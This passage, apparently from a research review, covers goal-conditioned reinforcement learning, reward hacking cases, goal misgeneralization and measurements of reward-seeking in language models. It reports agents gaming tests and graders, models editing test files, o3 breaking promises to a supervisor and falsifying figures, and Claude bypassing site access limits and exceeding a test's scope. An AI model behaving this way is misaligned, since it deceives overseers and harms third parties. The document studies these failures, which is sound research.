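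The first test used a simulated Fetch arm that had to reach a point while staying out of an invisible box. The arm could pass through the box, so only its policy could keep it out. Li and Zitnik trained RADT once, on 2 million steps with boxes up to 0.16 wide, and tested it on larger ones. They retrained the competing methods for every box size. AM-Lag learns from a penalty for entering the box, while WGCSL is a goal-reaching method that doesn't explicitly account for regions to avoid. Each cell below gives the share of steps inside the box, followed by the share of attempts that reached the goal.

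| Box width | RADT | AM-Lag | WGCSL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.16 | 5% / 99% | 1% / 95% | 46% / 100% |
| 0.20 | 16% / 98% | 26% / 96% | 59% / 100% |
| 0.24 | 41% / 100% | 46% / 96% | 73% / 99% |

At the smallest box size, WGCSL reached the goal in every attempt but spent nearly half its time in the box, which shows that success rate can be a poor measure of how an agent reaches its goal.

RADT did better than the retrained methods on the larger boxes, but at a width of 0.24 it still spent 41% of its steps inside. On the box size used in training, AM-Lag was better at staying out. The share of steps doesn't show how many attempts entered the box, which is what matters if a single entry would break something.

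In a U-shaped maze, the researchers trained RADT with three regions and tested it with up to seven. With seven, RADT and the retrained AM-Lag both spent 12.7% of their steps inside the regions, but RADT reached the goal 83% of the time, compared with 78% for AM-Lag. WGCSL spent 14.5% of its steps inside, so the extra input made only a small difference with seven regions.

One test simulated cell reprogramming, in which a sequence of genetic changes turns one type of cell into another. A goal alone isn't enough here, because some intermediate states could carry a risk of cancer even if the final cell is the one wanted. The researchers first ran the model with only a goal, found the intermediate state it visited most often, and then told it to avoid that state.

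The results depended on where the cell started. From one starting state, every path had gone through the unwanted state. With the new prompt none did, but the paths became longer. From another, visits to the unwanted state became less frequent. From a third, the model couldn't avoid the unwanted state but spent fewer steps in it. The model reached the target cell type in every run.

RADT's prompt has no number for how much avoiding a region is worth, unlike a forward-backward prompt, which sets this with a penalty. A user therefore can't specify that a short pass through one region is acceptable but that staying out of another matters more than almost anything else.

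### Asking for a particular return

A return-conditioned policy takes as input the total reward the user wants. *Decision Transformer* (2021) made this approach popular. The model learns to predict each action in recorded attempts at a task, given the state and the reward still to come in that attempt. To use it, a person chooses a target for the total reward. After each action, the program subtracts the reward earned from the target, so a target of 10 becomes 9 if the first action earns 1.

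Changing the target return can change how well the agent performs. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) points out that if the reward is forward speed, a low target can produce walking and a high one running. In the original experiments, the requested and achieved returns were highly correlated, and on some tasks they matched almost perfectly. But the 2024 paper reports that the two often differ considerably.

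Asking the policy for a higher score than any recorded attempt achieved sometimes works. In the video game Seaquest, the policy beat the best score in its data. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that nothing in training determines what the policy does with a target that was not in its data.

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives a small example of how asking a policy for a higher total than any in its training data can fail. An agent makes two choices in a row, each between an action worth 0 and one worth 1. The recorded attempts all earned a total of 1, some by choosing well first and others by choosing well second. When someone asks for 2, the policy may act as if the target were 1, the nearest total in its data. Half of the recorded attempts begin with the worse action, so the policy would also begin with it half the time. Q-learning could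 combine the good first choice from one attempt with the good second choice from another.

Setting a high target return can also lead a policy to gamble. Suppose one action always returns 5, and another returns 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Every recorded return of 10 came from the second action, so a policy asked for 10 will choose it, even though it returns only 1 on average. Luck causes a similar bias in hindsight relabelling.

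### What any input provides and what a goal adds

Changing an agent's reward weights, forward-backward vector or target return can redirect it without retraining, just as changing its goal can. All four methods require that the input varied during training and that the agent's experience covers what the user asks for. An agent can also learn to ignore its goal input.

Restricting how an agent reaches a final state requires an input that describes more than that state. Weights on jerk or effort can do this, as can penalties on particular states or a list of regions. In all of these experiments, though, the restriction was only a preference the policy had learned. Nothing physically stopped the arm from entering the box, so a robot that must never enter a region would need a separate mechanism to enforce that.

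The main advantage of a goal is that people can check whether the agent reached it. Tirinzoni and colleagues found that Meta Motivo reached 48% of its poses, a result anyone can understand. Its average return on the reward tasks was 152, which means little without the TD3 agents' average of 250 for comparison. Someone using a trained robot usually has no separately trained agent to compare it with, so a poor return is harder to recognise than a missed pose. Regions to avoid have the same advantage as goals, because a program can check whether the robot entered one.

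A goal also helps people predict where a competent agent will end up, though not how it will get there. People can expect a larger penalty on jerk to make movement smoother, but they cannot predict by how much. A target return is even less informative, because a robot arm given a target of half its usual score could move half as many blocks, or start late and work at full speed.

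## Reports of agents that exploited their objective

A success test, which checks whether a trained agent has reached its goal, often also supplies the reward during training. An agent may then find a way to pass the test without doing the task. This is one form of reward hacking, getting a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Much of the evidence about reward hacking consists of researchers' accounts of single agents. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their builders, of which 16 are new and 10 come from public sources such as interviews and blog posts. Some describe welcome surprises, such as a new strategy in the board game Go, but many describe exploits.

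Dharna and colleagues divide the exploits into two overlapping classes. In the first, the agent follows the rules of its environment, but the objective is flawed because it rewards something other than what the designer wanted. Designers usually repair this by changing what earns reward. In the second, the objective may be reasonable, but the environment has a bug or a missing rule that lets the agent skip the difficult part of the task. Designers usually respond by fixing the bug or adding the rule.

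For six of the accounts, we can test whether goals would have been safer by asking whether the exploit would still have worked if the designers had rewarded only the end state they wanted.

| Agent | What earned reward | End state as a goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racing boat in CoastRunners | points for hitting targets | the boat has finished the race |
| StarCraft units facing shielded enemies | damage to health and shields | every enemy unit is dead |
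| NetHack character | the game's score | the character has left the dungeon with the amulet |
| Pokémon player | screens unlike any seen before | the player has a gym badge |
| Robot claw | people's judgements of video clips | the object is in the claw |
| StarCraft units that left the field | probably winning the battle | every enemy unit is dead |

Nobody reran these agents with the goals in the last column, so the answers below come from analysis, not experiments. They concern only the training signal, and would be the same for a sparse reward for reaching the same end state, whether or not the policy received the goal as an input.

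### Rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known exploit. In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats and score points by hitting targets along the course, but the game doesn't directly reward progress around it. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead of racing, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

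The exploit works because the targets reappear after they are hit. Suppose a full race passes 40 targets, and a boat could make 16 circuits of the lagoon in the same time, hitting three targets on each. Circling would hit 48 targets, and the boat could keep circling after the race would have ended. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent probably wouldn't have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had no lagoon. A designer who read only the reward function would therefore have missed the problem.

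A goal of finishing the race would have prevented this exploit, because a boat that circles forever never finishes. If the race started and ended at the same line, though, a success test that checked only the boat's position could pass before the boat moved, so the state would have to record completed laps. The agent would also have to reach the finish by chance before it could learn from success, although it could practise reaching nearer points along the course.

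OpenAI suggested several directions for research but didn't report a fix. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate some of its attempts, and even a little feedback might have stopped the circling. Or a program could infer a common-sense reward from many similar games. A simpler fix would be to keep the reward but count each target only once.

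A similar exploit appeared in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. The designers wanted the agents to work together to defeat the enemy quickly, and rewarded them for reducing the enemies' health or shields. But one type of enemy, the Protoss, has shields that recover. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents spared Protoss units they could have killed, waited for the shields to recover, and damaged them again.

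To see why this pays, suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and a shield worth 50 points that takes 20 steps to grow back. Once the shield is down, killing the enemy immediately earns another 100 points. If the agents instead destroy the shield again every 20 steps, with $\gamma = 0.99$, they earn

$$\frac{50 \times 0.99^{20}}{1 - 0.99^{20}} \approx 225.$$

Sparing the enemy is worth more than twice as much as killing it, ignoring the risk from its attacks. Killing it would be the better choice only if each kill earned a bonus of more than about 125 points.

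A goal of killing every enemy would remove this incentive, since damage that doesn't lead to a win would bring no reward. It would also make learning harder for standard algorithms, although Nimonkar and colleagues trained contrastive agents to win similar battles given only a goal.

The StarCraft researchers patched the exploit, though Dharna and colleagues don't say how. One way would be to subtract points when a shield grows back, so that damaging it again only earns those points back. This is close to potential-based shaping, and it would keep the guidance that the agent would lose if it were given only a goal.

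### End states that agents almost never reach

In the text-based game NetHack, the player explores a dungeon full of monsters and wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and bringing it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that rewarding them alone gives agents nothing to learn from. So researchers commonly train agents on the game's score, which increases when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper.

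In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Dharna and colleagues do not report a fix. Making the amulet the goal would remove this exploit, because agents would earn nothing for staying near the surface. But they would also earn nothing for descending, so they would have almost nothing to learn from.

A series of nearer goals, such as reaching level 2 and then level 3, would give the agent more to learn from. But these goals, like the score, only approximate the real one. An agent could reach level 5 quickly by running down the stairs with a character too weak to survive there. Killing monsters on the early levels is useful preparation up to a point, but the agent can't tell from the score or a target level when to stop.

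The Pokémon agent had a similar problem with rare successes. In Pokémon Red, a player may take tens of thousands of actions before earning a badge by beating a gym leader. Peter Whidden wanted his agent to explore the game's world, so he rewarded it for seeing new screens. His program shrank each screen to a small image $x$, compared it with the stored images $x_i$, and gave a reward if none was a close match:

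$$r(x) = \mathbf{1}\big[\min_i \lVert x - x_i\rVert > \theta\big]$$

The program then stored the new image. At first the reward worked, and the agent quickly left the starting room. But it then got stuck in a part of the first town that had animated flowers and water and people walking around. These combine into a huge number of different screens. If ten of them moved independently and each had four positions, there would be about a million combinations, enough to keep rewarding an agent that hardly moved.

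Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold $\theta$ so that small animations no longer counted as new. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map. Replacing the novelty reward with a goal of earning a badge would also have stopped rewarding the flowers, but it would have been a worse fix because the agent would again have faced the long wait for a first success that the novelty reward was meant to shorten. Adding the goal to the old reward wouldn't have been enough either, because the agent would still have earned reward from the flowers.

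A nearer goal, such as reaching the next town, might have worked without the novelty reward. With hindsight relabelling, the agent could have learned from every walk. But it would have learned only how to get to places, and the game also requires winning battles and solving puzzles.

### Tests of success that agents fooled

In 2017, OpenAI researchers used human judgments instead of a handwritten reward to train a simulated robot claw to grasp objects. Evaluators occasionally watched two short clips of the robot and chose the one that came closer to the goal, and a program inferred a reward from these choices. Because the evaluators saw the scene from only one angle, the robot could appear to hold an object by moving its claw between the object and the camera. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

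A goal of having the object in the claw wouldn't have helped here, because people were already looking for that and couldn't see whether it was true. A goal image from the same camera would have had the same weakness, since a claw in front of the object can look much like a claw around it. In a simulator, a designer could probably prevent the exploit by checking the object's exact position or its contact with the claw, but a reward could use that better measurement too.

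This kind of failure also occurs when a program checks the end state. In one NetHack task, the agent has to find a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between levels 4 and 9. The reward function tested whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. An agent built by Klissarov and colleagues passed this test in 40% of attempts, an unprecedented result. The researchers found that it stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen change appearance at each step, so one of them often ended up looking like the Oracle.

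The task's objective was already an end state, and the agent still exploited it, so this case comes close to a direct trial of the alternative in the table. No algorithm previously tried on the task had found the trick. The new agent learned partly from a reward based on a language model's judgements of what looks like progress in NetHack. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that this reward helped the agent explore well enough to find rarer parts of the game. If they are right, a test that works for weak agents may fail for agents that explore better.

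OpenAI researchers trained another agent on videos of people playing the video game Minecraft, then rewarded it for obtaining items such as a crafting table. In the game, if a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory even though the player hasn't made it. The agent learned to do this, but the items were useless, so it couldn't go on to make a pickaxe. A goal of having a crafting table would have failed in the same way if the test for it had relied on the inventory display.

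The exploit didn't occur when the researchers started with an agent trained specifically on the first few minutes of human games, although the flaw in the test was still there. They think this agent was less likely to learn the exploit because it was already good enough at making real tools. An agent that can use real tools earns larger rewards than it would from fake ones, so the flaw was no longer the easiest source of reward.

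A language model often has to judge whether a goal written as a sentence has been met, and a system can fool that judge too. In a project called ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles meant to cover many combinations of skills, and another labelled the skills that each puzzle required. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that claimed its simple code required advanced skills, and the second model copied these claims into its labels. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labelling model. Like the fix for the claw, this changed the judge's input but not the desired outcome.

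### Faults in the environment

The StarCraft agents also found an exploit that didn't involve shields. Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments that had no extra rewards for partial progress. The units learned to run out of the area where the agents controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in program then took over and fought the battle quite well. The agents' rewards rose during training, and the researchers at first thought the agents were learning to fight.

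Without extra rewards, the objective was probably just to win, the same as the goal in the table, so restating that goal would have changed nothing. The goal stops agents from farming shields, but it still rewards them when they let another program win the fight for them. It doesn't require the agents to do the fighting themselves, and a list of dead enemies can't show who killed each one.

The researchers changed the simulator's boundary rules so that the built-in program could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues note that if the researchers had instead penalised the agents whenever the program stepped in, this case would have counted as a flawed objective. The classification therefore depends partly on how the researchers chose to fix the problem.

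Agents trained to play hide-and-seek found several faults of this kind. In an early version, the playing area had no edges, so the hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run away with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers added fixed walls and a penalty for leaving the area. The simulator also let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, and the seekers later learned to climb on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push ramps through the outer wall so that the seekers couldn't use them. Each exploit would still have helped a team given a goal such as "the seekers can't see the hiders" or, for the seekers, its opposite.

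An agent trained inside a neural network that imitates an environment can exploit the network's errors. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to avoid fireballs inside a network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that kept the imitation monsters from firing, and could make a fireball disappear as it formed. It would have met a goal of surviving in the imitation, but its trick wouldn't have worked in the real game. A success test can reveal this fault only if somebody runs it outside the training environment.

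The exploit in the collection with the highest potential cost could have damaged a fusion reactor. Researchers trained an agent to keep the plasma stable by controlling magnetic coils, and it succeeded for two seconds on the real machine. However, it used coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The attempt would still have met a goal of stable plasma, but the physicists asked the team not to use that method again. The team removed those coils from the agent's available actions and retrained it.

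This repair was stronger than a penalty for strain because it stopped the agent from using the coils at all. It was possible because the team could identify the coils in advance and the agent didn't need them. It would be harder to apply to an action that is sometimes safe and sometimes harmful.

### Claude and restrictions on the web

Trained language models receive many of their tasks as written instructions, which often describe an outcome. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what its model Claude did on real websites during tests and the company's own work. In two of the report's four groups of cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it could have stopped. In one, it reached data that a website had put behind an access token or a fee. In the other, it used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its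 own web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

Specifying the goal as an end state wouldn't have prevented these workarounds. If the task is to obtain some data, Claude can complete it by bypassing a barrier. A restriction on bypassing barriers has to be in the instructions or in the software that carries out Claude's actions.

In another case, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That description covers filling in a form on the page, and it doesn't distinguish a harmless form from a police tip line. In response, Anthropic changed the environment by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude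 Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

These cases are weaker evidence about goals than they may seem, because developers also use rewards to train language models. A workaround could come from habits that Claude learned in training as well as from the wording of the task. These cases also differ from the game exploits, where an agent repeated a trick because a known reward had reinforced it.

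### Why the reports give no rates

An account of an exploit proves that it can happen and often explains how. It doesn't show how often exploits happen, because nobody counted the agents that did what their designers wanted. Dharna and colleagues asked researchers for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". That is a sensible way to find exploits, but it leaves out uneventful projects. Their paper's conclusion that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI may well be true, but 26 stories chosen this way can't establish it.

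Most of the accounts involve rewards or scores, but that could be because more people use them. Suppose 1,000 projects use hand-written rewards, 100 use goals, and 5% of each produce an exploit that somebody reports. There would be 50 reports about rewards and 5 about goals, although the risk is the same. Even if the rate for goals were twice as high, there would still be five times as many reports about rewards.

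Counting reports by label would also make goals look safer than they are. Most goal-conditioned agents also train on a reward, so when one passes its success test without reaching the goal, the failure will probably be recorded as reward hacking. The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle passed its test this way, and Dharna and colleagues call this a reward hack.

Details can also change when people retell a story. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI's original report describes it as a game in Universe, the company's own training software. Dharna and colleagues also write that the StarCraft agents left the field after the researchers had patched the shield exploit, while Foerster says this happened in the first experiments without extra rewards. Neither discrepancy casts doubt on the exploits, but the second makes it harder to tell whether patching the shield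 exploit led the agents to leave the field.

A rate of exploitation requires a fixed set of attempts and a rule for what counts as an exploit. The BIRD researchers came close when they rated videos of humanoids and counted the clips that combined a high reward with unnatural movement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives a count, from a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked a model called Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

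That is 21% of runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate for this test is probably between about 11% and 35%. The task had a clear end state, so the result shows that an agent with a well-defined goal can break limits fairly often under some conditions. It can't show whether a reward would have been safer. Testing that would require a second set of runs in which the same model learned the same task from a reward that also penalised actions outside the test.

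## Tests of what reward-trained agents pursue

An agent that exploits its objective earns a high reward for behaviour nobody wanted. But an agent can earn its reward by doing exactly what its designers wanted and still have learned the wrong aim, because several aims can lead to the same behaviour in training. Researchers can tell these aims apart only by changing the environment or, with a language model, what the model believes about how its work is scored.

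### The coin at the end of the level

The founding experiment, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), used CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

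The trained agents reached the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong aim, even though the feedback in training was correct. It differs from reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward, because an agent that runs past the coin earns nothing.

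To see why training didn't prevent this, compare the real reward with one for reaching the end of the level:

$$R_{\text{coin}}(s) = 10\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{at the coin}], \qquad R_{\text{end}}(s) = 10\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{at the right-hand end}]$$

In the training levels, both conditions become true at the same moment, so every policy has the same return under either reward. A learning algorithm would receive the same data from both, however long it trained. Which aim the agent learns then depends on the network and the algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour aims that depend on simpler features or that yield reward more often.

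Moving the coin to a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and moving it in more levels helped further. If an agent that always runs right hits a randomly placed coin by accident 30% of the time, going for the coin earns an average of $0.02 \times 0.7 \times 10 = 0.14$ more points per level than always running right. This advantage is small compared with the 10 points for a coin, but without the moved coins it would be zero.

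Small variations in training may not be enough, though. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when they put the cheese elsewhere. When they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept using the location as a guide until that region was quite large.

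In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered, so whether this counts as a failure depends on which one the designer wanted the agent to pursue.

An agent can also come to pursue a means as if it were the end. In one game, an agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

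### Which aim the agent learned

Running to the right-hand end of a level is consistent with at least two aims, moving right and reaching the wall. To test which aim the agent had, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

However, the agent also contained a critic, a network that estimates the return from each state and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. So the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

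This makes it risky to speak of a trained agent's aim as if it were written down somewhere inside the agent. Langosco and colleagues instead define goal misgeneralization by behaviour. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it were following a rule that doesn't optimise anything. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

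Writing CoinRun's objective as a goal would not have solved the problem by itself. If a program computed the reward from the goal "reach the coin", the training data would be the same. The agent could already see the coin's position on the screen, but it could succeed without using that information.

### An aim that fits every training task

Language models can learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards, where the grader is the program or model that scores their answers in training. No CoinRun agent could represent this aim. The table compares it with two other aims in CoinRun, supposing an agent could hold it and always judged correctly what the grader rewards.

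| Aim | Coin at the end | Coin moved | Coin moved, but the grader wrongly pays for reaching the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach the end of the level | rewarded | rarely rewarded | rewarded |
| Reach the coin | rewarded | rewarded | rarely rewarded |
| Do what the grader rewards | rewarded | rewarded | rewarded |

Moving the coin exposes an agent that has learned only to reach the end of the level. Neither this test nor any other training level can expose an agent that has learned to seek the grader's approval, because that agent does whatever the grader rewards.

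Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define a model as more reward-seeking the more its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. A model that has only learned habits that happen to score well isn't reward-seeking by this definition. The definition covers models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to their weights. A model can be reward-seeking in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

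Some models write about their graders in their reasoning, but this doesn't reliably show how much their beliefs about the grader affect their behaviour. A model can act on a belief without mentioning it, or mention it and then do something else. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs about the grader and measured how much their behaviour changed.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

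Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is a simple way to change a model's beliefs, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. When the researchers tried it with GPT-5.5, in one example the model treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

They instead used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented texts, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that all treat a false claim as true. The texts described what various parties prefer and never how AI models behave, since a model could simply imitate such behaviour. The experiment had four steps:

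1. The researchers chose a pair of alternatives with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in Python code.
2. They trained one copy of the model on texts in which the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones.
3. They trained another copy on texts with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used double quotes.

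The texts have to describe both parties. In early trials they described only one, and models assumed that the others agreed with it. A model that aimed to please users might then follow the grader's preference because it assumed users shared that preference.

If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses double quotes, $G$ is the grader's preference and $U$ is the users', the measure is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(G_{\text{double}}, U_{\text{single}}) - \operatorname{logit} R(G_{\text{single}}, U_{\text{double}}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$$

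A positive $\Delta$ means that the model sides with the grader. The logit makes changes in rates comparable even when a rate is already close to 0% or 100% and has little room to move.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models for which they knew the right answer. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute the failure to that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. This is plausible, since training had moved the model somewhat towards users, but they gave the explanation only after seeing the result.

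### Promises and quotation marks in o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and both directions. The parties included the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The researchers expected EU law to matter least to a model writing code.

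Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whichever party opposed it. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, the gap between the two sides stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints learn more from any document. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks and in a task about promises, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets of tasks.

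Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In their Broken Promises task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can then complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

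| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. In one example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats broken commitments as failures, then reasoned that the grader runs tests on the code. It made the promise and broke it.

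The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it was given any of the documents, so the documents about task completion hardly changed its behaviour. Most of the gap comes from the copy whose documents said that the grader rewards honesty. That copy became honest even though its documents also said that leadership preferred finishing the task. The early checkpoint became more honest with either set of documents, perhaps because both drew attention to promises and honesty.

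In a second task, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in regulatory reports. The gap between the two copies was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

### Models that learned to cheat

If the method works, it should also give high scores to models that have learned to cheat for reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two such models, based on gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Both had been trained on programming problems with a reward for passing tests, and had learned to edit the test files.

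Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on short Python tasks, where a program can build a list in a single expression or with a loop. The average gap in favour of the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than test editing. Redwood's staff also had the impression that the gpt-oss model had become the stronger reward-seeker.

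These figures cover one stylistic feature on one set of simple tasks. Across the other features and tasks, the cheating models generally leaned further towards the grader than the original models. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 in the promise task, where the estimates were very uncertain.

### How far the o3 result extends

The evidence that reward-seeking rises during training comes from a single run of one model. Most of the tasks were short, and in some of the more complicated settings the documents had less effect because the models didn't always recall them. The finetuning also produces a new model, and the researchers didn't check broadly whether the finetuning had changed anything besides the intended beliefs.

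Small differences between the documents, such as how believable they made each party, could exaggerate the grader's influence at any one checkpoint. These differences can't easily explain a rise in that influence from one checkpoint to the next, because the researchers gave every checkpoint the same documents. The method also compares only the parties the researchers chose, and a model might give more weight to something they left out, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave.

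In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have made it reward-seeking, which would mean that the o3 result does not hold for every model. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable measurements, and they warn that a null result on a new model could also come from a poor set-up.

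Other companies' models do show signs of attention to graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found internal signals that distinguished training tasks by how easy they were to cheat on. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the model was using the representation. This finding doesn't depend on invented documents.

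### The Price equation

A theory of how unrewarded traits spread could help explain why training might make a model more reward-seeking when nobody intended it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) borrows such a theory from evolutionary biology. Male widowbirds with long tails have more offspring, and foxes that breeders selected only for tameness also developed floppy ears. Similarly, a trait that often appears in highly rewarded answers can spread through training without earning any reward itself.

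Let $s(x,a)$ measure how strongly answer $a$ to prompt $x$ shows the trait. For example, it could be 1 if the answer follows a hint and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level $T_t$ is the average of $s$ over the model's answers at training step $t$. One update changes the probability of each answer by a factor

$$\omega_t(x,a) = \frac{P_{t+1}(x,a)}{P_t(x,a)}$$

The new trait level is the old average with each answer weighted by this factor, $T_{t+1} = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s]$. The probabilities still add up to 1, so the average of $\omega_t$ is 1, and

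$$\Delta T_t = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s] - \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t]\,\mathbb{E}_t[s] = \operatorname{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s)$$

This is the Price equation for a trait visible in the answer. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. For traits inside the network, the equation has a second term, $\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]$, because an update can change how strongly the same answer activates an internal feature.

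Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them correct, and follows a hint in 40 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones, or 50% of all answers. An update then makes correct answers 1.2 times as likely and wrong answers 0.8 times as likely. The model now follows the hint in $(40 \times 1.2 + 10 \times 0.8)/100 = 56\%$ of answers, even though it was never rewarded for following hints. If it had followed the hint equally often in correct and wrong answers, the share would have stayed at 50%.

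The equation also describes what happened in CoinRun. In the training levels, "reached the coin" and "reached the end" have the same score on every attempt, so they have the same covariance with $\omega_t$ and spread at the same rate.

### Hints that are right half the time

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model with half a billion parameters. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a remark that another person had suggested one of the options. Only correct answers earned a reward. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%, and tested whether changing one wrong suggestion to another changed the model's answer.

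When the suggestions had been right at least half the time in training, the model eventually followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they had been right 10% or 25% of the time, suggestions had almost no effect by the end. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess, so following it doesn't make reward more likely.

The 50% result limits what can be concluded from CoinRun. Half of the training questions rewarded ignoring the suggestion, whereas only 2% of CoinRun levels had a moved coin, yet the model still ended up with the unwanted trait. A likely reason is that the intended behavior was harder to learn. The CoinRun agent could already move around the level and only had to change its destination, but arithmetic may have been much harder for this small model than copying a suggestion. Examples that separate two aims help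 most when the agent can learn the intended one.

The equation's estimates differed from the measured changes in hint-following by less than 0.033 on average. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a larger model as it trained on word problems, while keeping the layers that produced those features frozen. Features that were associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers generally became less active. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

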